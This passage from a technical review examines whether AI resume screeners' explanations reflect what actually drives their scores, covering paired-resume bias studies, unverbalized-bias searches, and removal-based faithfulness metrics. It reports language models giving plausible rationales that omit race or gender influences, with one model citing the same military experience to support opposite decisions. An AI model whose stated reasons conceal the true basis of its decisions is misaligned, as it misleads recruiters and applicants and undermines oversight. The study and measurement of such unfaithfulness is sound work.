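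A model that receives the three parts of candidate C's score (0.50 for skills, 1.80 for employers and 0.90 for the combination) can write that C ranks first mainly because of similar past employers. A model that receives only C's resume, the job description and the total of 3.20 has no information about this. It would probably write about skills, because job descriptions are mostly about skills. Both explanations would look equally authoritative to a recruiter. Similarly, the explanations beside HiredScore's requirement verdicts look the same whether the model writes them before or after the verdict.

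### LinkedIn's two models

*LANTERN* describes how LinkedIn built its separate rating and explanation models. The product is for job seekers, who see a rating of high, medium or low when they open a job posting.

Members rarely ask for the reasons, so the rating model handles 30 times as many requests as the explanation model and has to be fast. It has 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training) and answers 95% of requests within 0.3 seconds. The explanation model has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up to 7.2 seconds to answer 95% of its requests. Running it for every rating would be expensive.

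LinkedIn's researchers tried to keep the two models consistent by training both from the same teacher:

1. A strong commercial model, such as GPT-4o, reads pairs of member profiles and jobs. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a fit level.
2. Experts discard the poor outputs, and the researchers train an in-house model on the rest.
3. The in-house model labels a much larger set of pairs, and the rating model learns to predict those labels.
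4. The explanation model learns to imitate the in-house model's text.

Both final models also take the same input, the member's profile and a shortened list of the job's requirements. The explanation model can optionally receive the rating as well.

The explanation model's training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\ell_{\text{exp}} = 0.1\,\ell_{\text{CE}} + 0.9\,\ell_{\text{KD}}$$

The first error is large when the model gives a low probability to the words of a reference explanation, and the second is large when its probabilities for each next word differ from the teacher's. Neither error is based on comparing the explanation with the rating, which can enter only as part of the input. The explanation model also learns from a teacher that reasons before it rates. The rating model, however, outputs a category without writing out any reasoning, so the member sees its rating next to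 an imitation of the reasoning that the teacher might have written.

The researchers tested the two models separately. They scored the explanations with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts have in common. With the best training method, the explanation model scored 0.79 out of 1 against the teacher's text. A high score doesn't guarantee that the texts agree. For example, "The candidate meets the licence requirement" and "The candidate fails the licence requirement" share five of their six words, for a score of 0.83.

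In *LANTERN*, human reviewers checked the explanations for false statements and unsupported reasons, and found the small model about as good as the commercial teacher model. Online, the system raised the rate at which members applied for jobs by 0.24% and the number of qualified applications by 0.28%. But the paper gives no figure for how often the rating and the explanation agree.

Explanations could agree with every rating and still not be faithful. Suppose the invented scorer's output for C were converted to the rating "high", and an explanation model wrote that C has solid experience and half of the required skills. The text would fit the rating, but it wouldn't mention that the rating depends mostly on past employers. Giving the explanation model the rating makes agreement easier and less informative, because a model that can justify any rating will also justify a wrong one. Disagreement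 is more informative, because a text that describes a poor match can't be the reason for a high rating.

Roy and colleagues make the same distinction. They checked whether models' reasons were consistent with the resume and the screening rules, but note that this can't establish whether the reasons reflect the model's internal calculation. Models often failed even this easier check by giving justifications that didn't fit their decisions, although users or applicants in these tests were trying to manipulate the result.

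### The same resume under two names

To test whether reasons are faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the decision. They can find this out with paired resumes, because if the two versions differ only in the name and pronouns, nothing else in them can explain a consistent difference in outcomes.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked eight language models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They started with 120 real resumes, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each remaining resume names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

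With a simple prompt, the instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. These were the results on race for the commercial models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google):

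| Prompt | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | Not measurable |
| With details about Meta, top 10% only | Reasoning, then yes or no | Gap returns |

Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting everything about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

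The gap disappeared when the models wrote reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning affects decisions. This is a problem if an employer runs the yes-or-no version on thousands of applicants and asks for reasoning only when somebody complains. The reasoning then comes from a set-up that makes different decisions from the one that rejected the applicant.

Where the gap appeared alongside written reasoning, the reasoning never mentioned its cause. Karvonen and Marks searched the texts for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no justification that cited race or gender. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which its developer had specifically trained to reason, and it chose Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 resumes, and none of the reasoning mentioned race or gender.

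One of these resumes described an IT specialist with an engineering degree and a military career. The applicant got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, with Claude describing the government experience as transferable, but was turned down under the name Todd Baker, which Claude justified in part by saying the experience was mainly in government and the military. Claude used the same fact to support opposite decisions. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

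Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning reflects its decision more closely when the task is too hard to solve without that reasoning. A model can judge a resume without working through any steps, so its written reasoning can omit factors that affected the judgment.

Removing the name doesn't solve the problem, because other details can be proxies for race. When Karvonen and Marks removed personal details and added membership of a college's alumni network, open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal prestige as well as race, so they looked for evidence inside the models.

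They compared the models' internal states for text about different groups and found a direction $u$ that corresponded to race and another for gender. They then shifted every internal state $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

Here $d$ stands for race or gender, and $\langle v,u_d\rangle$ measures how far the state leans towards one group. After this change, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5, including those from college names. This is good evidence that a representation of race influenced the open models' decisions, but the check of the written reasons covered commercial models.

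The experiment also differs from real hiring because its prompts described the company at length but barely described the job, and its resumes covered only one field.

### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other influences:

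1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests concepts that might affect decisions.
2. Another model edits each application to make a concept more prominent in one version and less prominent in the other.
3. The model under test reasons about both versions and decides.
4. A statistical test checks whether the decisions that flip do so more often in one direction than the other.
5. A further model checks whether the reasoning cites the concept as a factor. If it does so in more than 30% of the flipped cases, the software drops the concept.

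Arcuschin and colleagues call the remaining factors "unverbalized biases", using "bias" to mean any systematic influence, fair or unfair. They tested six models on 1,336 hiring cases from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

In hiring, five of the six models favoured women, and four favoured names or affiliations associated with Black applicants. The effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the largest in the earlier experiment, which fits with the finding that written reasoning can reduce the gap. The search also found influences that nobody had thought to test on these data:

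| Influence | Task | Models | Increase in approvals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Proficiency in English | Loans | Gemma 3 (both sizes), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | Gemma 3 (both sizes) | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

The experiment found that formal writing influenced loan decisions, but didn't establish that such writing affects hiring. Speaking Spanish could be a good reason to interview someone for a job with Spanish-speaking customers. If the model used that reason without mentioning it, the explanation would be unfaithful even though the decision was sound.

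An influence classed as "unverbalized" can still appear in some of the reasoning. Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues also found many other influences in hiring, such as international experience and living near the job, that were discussed openly in the reasoning.

Training a model to reason didn't seem to make its stated reasons more complete. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unverbalized biases on the loan task as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a comparable model without that training.

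To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in one model's instructions. The software found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly ignored all 40 that it was told to state openly. The individual findings are less certain, because a third of them, across the three tasks, have confidence intervals that include zero. The edits can also change more than the intended concept. An automatic check removed 42% of the candidate concepts for this reason, but it probably missed some.

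### Comparing what explanations mention with what matters

The experiments on names and hidden concepts test whether an explanation leaves out a particular influence. An explanation can also cite something that had no effect. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure both errors together and call the result causal concept faithfulness.

For each concept $C$ in a question $x$, they first measure the causal effect. They change the concept's value from $c$ to $c'$, ask the model again many times, and measure how much the distribution of its answers $Y$ shifts:

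$$CE(x,C) = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

$C'$ is the set of alternative values. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the answers are distributed as before and grows as they change. The explanation-implied effect, $EE$, is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

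$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(CE(x,\cdot),\,EE(x,\cdot)\big)$$

In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, in 70% of trials. By the formula, the swap had an effect of about 0.42. The model's explanations cited traits and skills over 80% of the time and age in most cases, but never gender.

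The main experiments used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses per question. None of these scores is therefore a measurement of resume screening. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true value:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
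| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and the averages hide serious failures. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had a large effect (0.28) on GPT-3.5's answers, but only 2% of its explanations mentioned it. GPT-3.5's score on the question was still high (0.72) because its explanations always mentioned the other influential concept, the men's tasks.

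GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between the two men, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the question was still ambiguous. Apparently, the information about wealth had led it to decline. A resume screener could similarly attribute a cautious score to thin evidence when a sensitive detail had caused it.

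The medical questions show that models also omit factors that nobody would want to hide. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

The measure is limited when applied to C, because a correlation across only two concepts is always +1 or -1 unless one of the sets of numbers doesn't vary. If every rationale for C cited skills and one in ten cited past employers, the correlation would be -1, because removing the skills would lower C's score by 1.40 and removing the similar employers would lower it by 2.70. Matton and colleagues also had few concepts per question, and dealt with this by pooling information across questions.

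### Models that can report their own weights

Models can sometimes describe what drives their decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set out to test this with decisions whose basis they controlled. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice, such as condos, loans or vacations. Every choice was between two options with five attributes. For each attribute, they drew a random weight $\omega_i$ between -100 and +100, and the decision-maker always chose the option $o$ with the higher total:

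$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the decision-makers' weights. The models then made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. These closely matched the decision-makers' weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87).

In separate sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and -0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually want. They also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because those sessions didn't include any.

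Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them also improved somewhat.

This is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 is still too low for a dependable explanation. If the weights followed a bell curve, explanations with a correlation of 0.54 would put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, and those with a correlation of 0.75 about 77% of the time. These figures are approximate because the real weights were spread evenly. A recruiter who wants to know whether skills or employers mattered more would get the wrong answer fairly often.

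The task was also easier than explaining a resume score. The prompt listed the attributes, the rule was a plain weighted sum, and the model wasn't told to ignore any attribute. By contrast, the invented scorer's product term has no single weight to report, and a prompt that forbids the use of race may discourage a model from mentioning it. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine their own processes. Their result shows that accurate self-reports are possible, so language models don't inevitably make the omissions seen in hiring experiments.

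### The direction of bias in newer models

The experiments that examined written reasons in hiring used models from 2025 or earlier, and their results may not hold for later models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. In the table, a positive gap favours White names. The last column totals the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

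| Model | Release | Gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | -3.01 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | -1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | -0.14 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | -0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | -1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 1.6 points. Human employers also favoured White names in the field experiment on which the audit is based. Every later model either favoured Black names or had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while the later models favoured women or neither gender.

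Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the evidence for the earlier direction comes from a single model. The 2026 models don't clearly show a move towards neutrality either, since three of the four still favoured Black names. Roy and colleagues, whose caste test found no overall pattern, also found little or no bias by race or ethnicity.

Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers, so their audit can't show whether newer models give more faithful reasons. It does show that readers can't correct for an omission by assuming it always disadvantages the same group.

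### Do small omissions matter?

A defender of written rationales could object that these effects are small. If a name changes the interview rate by 3 points, the great majority of applicants would get the same decision under either name, and reasons that cite skills and experience may describe those decisions well. On this view, a rationale that omits race is no worse than one that omits the resume's formatting.

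The objection holds for the typical applicant but not for those near a cut-off. Suppose the invented scorer also deducted 0.10 points for certain names, and the recruiter read every resume with at least 2.70 points. If B had one of those names, B's score would drop from 2.74 to 2.64, and the recruiter wouldn't read the resume. The deduction wouldn't change the outcome for A or C. A rationale about B's skills and employers would account for almost all of B's score but omit the reason for the rejection. Small effects also add up, since a gap of 3 percentage points in the interview rate amounts to about 300 interviews across 10,000 applicants.

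Another version of the objection is that the influence exists only in aggregate. A single flipped decision may be due to chance, so no individual rationale is clearly wrong. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The racial pattern appears in the difference between those totals, not in any single pair.

But the applicants in each pair differed only in their names, and Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time. The name therefore probably decided most of the 1,396 cases, including the 443 that went against the overall pattern. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant racial gap, yet it gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs. Some of these differences may be chance, since online models can answer the same prompt differently even at this setting. Matton and colleagues collected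 50 responses per question, and repeating each pair in the same way would separate chance from the name's influence, so that the influence could be measured for a single applicant.

The rationales in the Williams and Baker case presented the same military career as an asset for Williams and a drawback for Baker. Adding "the name also played a small part" to Baker's rationale would not have fixed it, because Williams got an interview despite the same supposed drawback.

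## Tests that remove inputs and measure the change

If C ranks first because of past employers, C's score should fall sharply when those employers are removed from the resume. In a removal test, the tester removes the inputs that an explanation names, scores the resume again, and measures the change. The tester only needs to be able to score altered resumes, so a customer can test a closed product. But the result depends heavily on what replaces the removed input and on which change counts as success.

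### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Two of the standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Write $s(x)$ for the score of a resume, $R$ for the inputs that the explanation names, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the resume without those inputs, and $x_R$ for the resume with only those inputs:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

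$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after removing the inputs named in the explanation. A large drop is better because it means that the score depended on those inputs. Sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because a small drop means that the named inputs are almost enough to produce the score.

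An explanation can get a sufficiency of 0 just by naming every input, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same length. For candidate C, take two explanations that name one input each:

| Explanation | Replacement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Empty profile | 1.40 | 2.70 |
| Employer similarity | Empty profile | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| Skills | Pool average | -0.56 | 0.90 |
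| Employer similarity | Pool average | 0.90 | -0.56 |

"Employer similarity" is the better explanation by both measures, whichever replacement the tester chooses.

The negative values are correct because C matches fewer skills than the average candidate, so giving C average skills raises the score from 3.20 to 3.76. C's skills lowered the score by 0.56, which makes "skills" a poor explanation of C's high score even though they affected it. A measure that ignored the sign would count that effect as an influence. The sufficiency of "employer similarity" is also negative because C's employers combined with average skills give the same 3.76, which is higher than C's actual score.

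With two inputs, removing one is the same as keeping the other, so the comprehensiveness of "skills" always equals the sufficiency of "employer similarity". The two measures therefore can't disagree about which of these two explanations is better, though they can when there are three or more inputs.

For explanations that attach numbers to the inputs, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposed a measure called infidelity. The tester subtracts some amount $I$ from the inputs, uses the attributions $\phi$ to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error. Infidelity is the average over many such changes:

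$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better, and 0 means the explanation predicted every change exactly. LIME's coefficients for C, fitted very close to C, were 2.8 for skills and 3.0 for employers. Multiplying them by C's inputs of 0.5 and 0.9 gives predicted drops of 1.40 and 2.70. A Shapley value already refers to the whole input, so it is itself the prediction.

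| Set to zero | Actual drop | LIME's prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Employers | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| Both | 3.20 | 4.10 | 3.20 |

If the tester removes one input at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.20. If the tester always removes both inputs together, the Shapley values have 0 and LIME has 0.81, because LIME counts the 0.90 points for the combination twice. The scorer, the candidate and the explanations are the same in both tests.

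### Measuring the order or the cut-off

For rankings, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, replaced the drop in score with Kendall's tau. Let $\pi$ be the original order, $\pi_R$ the order when every item keeps only the named features, and $\pi_{\setminus R}$ the order when every item loses them:

$$\text{validity} = \tau(\pi_R, \pi) \qquad \text{completeness} = -\tau(\pi_{\setminus R}, \pi)$$

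Validity corresponds to sufficiency and completeness to comprehensiveness, but higher is better for both. Completeness here does not mean that attributions add up to a total. Ranking by employer similarity alone puts A, B and C in their real order, and ranking by skills alone reverses it. "Employer similarity" therefore scores +1 on both measures, and "skills" scores -1 on both. Once the strong applicant D joins the pool, "employer similarity" falls to a validity of 0.67 and a completeness of 0.

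When features are correlated, an explanation can have high validity but low completeness. If a ranker uses both years of experience and years since graduation, either one may be enough to rebuild the order, so an explanation that names only one has high validity. But removing that feature barely changes the order, because the ranker still has the other, so completeness is low.

Singh and colleagues found this in practice. On the web-search data MQ2008, they explained each ranking with five of the 46 features. These are the averages for a ranker trained on pairs of documents:

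| How the five features were chosen | Validity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.24 | -0.72 |
| Highest SHAP values for the top document | 0.38 | -0.52 |
| Greedy search | 0.29 | -0.37 |
| Greedy search that avoids redundant features | 0.62 | -0.62 |

The search that avoids redundancy has by far the highest validity, but removing its five features changes the ranking little more than removing five random ones. The plain greedy search tends to pick correlated features together, which gives it the best completeness but validity not much above chance.

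On the MSLR data, which has 136 features, no method chose five features with a validity above 0.11. An exhaustive search over sets of three features reached about 0.3, so the methods missed better explanations, but even 0.3 is low. When a ranker uses hundreds of inputs, as Eightfold's does, a screen that lists five reasons may be unable to explain much of the order, however well the reasons are chosen.

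Instead of using a single replacement value, *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) varies a feature across its whole valid range in steps of 0.01 and measures the greatest disruption to the ranking. This test would be uninformative for C, because lowering either input far enough moves C from first place to last.

A recruiter with a cut-off cares only whether the applicant still passes. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) has yes-or-no versions of both tests for classifiers, which carry over easily. An explanation gets a point for comprehensiveness if removing the named inputs changes the decision, and a point for sufficiency if keeping only those inputs preserves it. Suppose the recruiter reads the top two resumes, and the tester alters only C's:

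| Inputs kept from C | Empty profile for the rest | Pool average for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Skills only | 0.50, not read | 2.30, read |
| Employers only | 1.80, not read | 3.76, read |

Both explanations pass the comprehensiveness test and fail the sufficiency test against the empty profile. Both results reverse against the pool average. C needs some skills and some similar employers to get read, but would still get read if either one were average.

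### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine such conflicts formally. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model score, one input and one pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ that the criteria put in opposite orders. In symbols, $e$ is more faithful by criterion $F$, and $e'$ is more faithful by criterion $F'$:

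$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

One example is enough to prove this, and they construct a single one that covers comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. The input has four yes-or-no features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing just one feature costs 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on which one it is. Three explanations assign different numbers to the features, and the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's top two:

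| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the most faithful by exactly one criterion. Removing feature 1 alone changes the score by far the most, but that effect depends on other features being present, since features 1 and 2 by themselves score only 1 point. The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone therefore has the worst sufficiency. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the example doesn't rely on an erratic model. It doesn't show how often the ranking of real explanations reverses between criteria.

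Shanklin and colleagues then rewrite eight published criteria in a common three-part form: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria don't all measure the same quantity. A list of reasons such as "skills, employers" could mean that the score depended on these inputs, or that they are enough to produce it. If the list includes numbers, readers may also take them as predictions of how the score would change if the inputs changed. Each reading needs a different test.

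They advise deciding what the explanation claims based on how people will use it, choosing a criterion to match, and publishing the choice with its justification. They apply this to the notices that American lenders send to applicants they reject. A notice explains why the lender refused a loan instead of granting it, so they argue for a replacement profile close to the approval threshold. A proposal from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo allowed such a profile, but its example used a much stronger applicant.

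For a ranked list with two places, the corresponding reference for A is B, the last person whose resume gets read. Because the outcome to explain is now a low score, comprehensiveness has to measure how much the score rises instead of how much it falls. If B's employers replace A's, A's score rises by 1.14, to 3.18, enough for second place. If B's skills replace A's, the score falls by 0.32. As explanations of A's rejection, "employers" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 1.14 and "skills" has -0.32. A tester who measured the fall in score would conclude that skills were the better explanation.

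The advice doesn't settle everything, as Shanklin and colleagues' own case shows. Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would fix this, but it fails when two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger the same penalty. Removing one then changes nothing, so both are ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice between the two approaches open, but their framework makes a vendor's choice visible, so that somebody can dispute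 it.

### Tests that resemble the method they test

The infidelity results for C follow a general pattern. According to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, many well-known explanation methods are optimal for infidelity under one particular way of changing the inputs. A method built around removing one input at a time will do well in a test that removes one input at a time, and its score reflects that similarity more than its faithfulness.

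Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the best explanation can depend on how the test changes the inputs, even when the score is a plain weighted sum. Suppose a scorer gives 0.2 points per year of experience and 1 point per certificate, and an applicant has ten years and one certificate. Replacing an input with zero removes 2 points for experience and 1 for the certificate, so the best explanation lists experience first. If the test instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to an input, the average change is 0.1 points for experience and 0.5 for certificates, so the best explanation lists certificates first. In general, the optimal methods include integrated gradients for zero replacement and saliency, which uses only the slope of the score, for added noise.

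Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They used the deletion test, which removes the pixels a method rates most important first and tracks how quickly the output falls. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on what replaced the removed pixels. The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and restores the important pixels first. It ranked the methods more consistently, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the model had learned from, so this consistency is only weak evidence in its favor.

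In two studies of ranking explanations, the winning method was the one that estimates or optimises the quantity used in the test. Singh and colleagues searched for features with high validity, measured validity, and found that their method clearly beat SHAP. Heuss and colleagues treated the Shapley values that RankingSHAP estimates as the correct answer, and RankingSHAP did far better than the other methods. On the same MQ2008 data, five-feature explanations from a greedy method closely related to Singh and colleagues' misplaced the three most important features by an average of about 21 places, similar to random numbers. Sarpong and Commey likewise report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

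*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents a method for explaining language models that came second or third in deletion tests and did slightly worse on insertion. The paper explains these results by saying that the method spreads importance over many words, so a little noise can swap their order. It then points to its own new metrics, on which the method does better. The explanation may well be right, but a vendor could use the same reasoning to dismiss any test it failed.

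An explanation can also score well legitimately, because it resembles the model it explains. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) studies models that classify microscope slides by combining many small tiles. Rankings based on attention, the weight the model gives each tile when combining them, often do well on deletion because those weights are part of the calculation. Even so, no ranking was best on all three of the paper's measures.

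A tester can reduce the problem by using more than one replacement and choosing them before seeing any explanations. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) specifies three replacements for its deletion test. Some inputs also make the test too easy. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, never removes the most recent value of the quantity being forecast. The model copies that value straight to its output, so any ranking that put it first would look faithful. A resume scorer that takes an earlier match score as an input would need the same exception.

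### Retraining after removal

When a model performs worse after inputs are removed, the test can't distinguish the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar, incomplete input. Picard and colleagues attribute this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the features that the explanations rank highest from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much less accurate the new model is. Because the new model was trained on incomplete inputs, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain the loss.

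The cost is that the test now examines a different model. In the invented pool, employer similarity falls by 0.3 whenever the share of matched skills rises by 0.2. A new scorer trained without employers could therefore learn this formula:

$$S' = 3.3 + 1.3k - 3k^2$$

The new scorer, retrained without employers, gives A 2.04, B 2.74 and C 3.20, exactly as before. It has learned instead that, among these candidates, fewer matched skills go with a higher score. ROAR would therefore make employers look unimportant, even though removing the similar employers lowers the original scorer's score for C by 2.70 points.

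Three candidates are far too few to train a model, but any pool with strongly correlated inputs carries the same risk. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR outside their framework because it changes the model instead of observing how a fixed model responds. Its result measures how much useful information a feature adds to the data. That is useful to an employer that wants to drop an input, but it can't explain one applicant's score. Customers could seldom run ROAR because they have neither the vendor's training data nor the means to retrain a large language model.

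### Random explanations and randomized weights

Removing "skills" lowers C's score by 1.40 points out of 3.20. That is a large drop, but removing one of C's two inputs at random would lower the score by 2.05 on average, so "skills" does worse than chance. Without such a control, a comprehensiveness value is hard to interpret, especially in a scorer where removing almost any input lowers the score.

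Recent work usually includes such a test. The input in *TabSHAP* (2026) is a list of labelled fields in a language model's prompt, much like a parsed resume. The paper deletes the fields one by one in order of importance and compares the fall in the model's confidence with the fall under a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does the same for a numerical output and adds a significance test. Over 30 sales series, masking inputs in the explanation's order changed the forecasts significantly faster than masking them in random order. But the advantage varied between series by about as much as its average, so a vendor could report a similarly convincing average while the explanations of many individual applicants did no better than chance.

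A random ranking of inputs is an easy baseline to beat. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* also tests the reverse of the explanation's ranking, which should do worse than chance if the original is good. *GNN-VIEW* adds a simple baseline that ignores the model and ranks inputs by their size. For a resume, the equivalent might be to rank sections by length, and an elaborate attribution method that can't beat that ranking has contributed little.

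Another kind of control changes the model rather than the resume. The tester replaces the scorer's learned weights with random numbers, progressively or all at once, and generates the explanation again. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on anything the scorer learned. In a related check, the tester trains a model on shuffled labels, so that there is nothing real to learn. Picard and colleagues recall that the original checks of this kind showed that some image-explanation methods depended only on the picture.

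Suppose the random weights turn the invented scorer into $2k + 0.5e$. C's score becomes 1.45, and the Shapley values against an empty profile change from 0.95 and 2.25 to 1.00 and 0.45. A display that reads "matches 5 of 10 required skills" doesn't change, so it fails. A written rationale from a separate model also fails if that model never receives the score. If it receives the score, the text will probably change, but perhaps only from praise to criticism. That would show that the text depends on the score and not on how the scorer computed it.

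An explanation can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. The tester also needs access to the weights, which vendors rarely give. Measuring how little explanations change between similar resumes is no substitute, because an explanation that is identical for everybody would be the most stable, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out.

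### What a passed test establishes

If "employer similarity" passes with a comprehensiveness of 2.70, well above the 2.05 of a random pick, then C's score depends on past employers. This is direct evidence about the scorer, and it doesn't depend on how plausible the explanation sounds. The result holds for this candidate and this output, with an empty profile as the replacement.

The same result shows little about how the score depends on employers or skills. With an empty profile as the baseline, the altered scorer from the discussion of impossibility results would give C the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency values, even though adding a sixth matched skill lowers C's score under that scorer instead of raising it.

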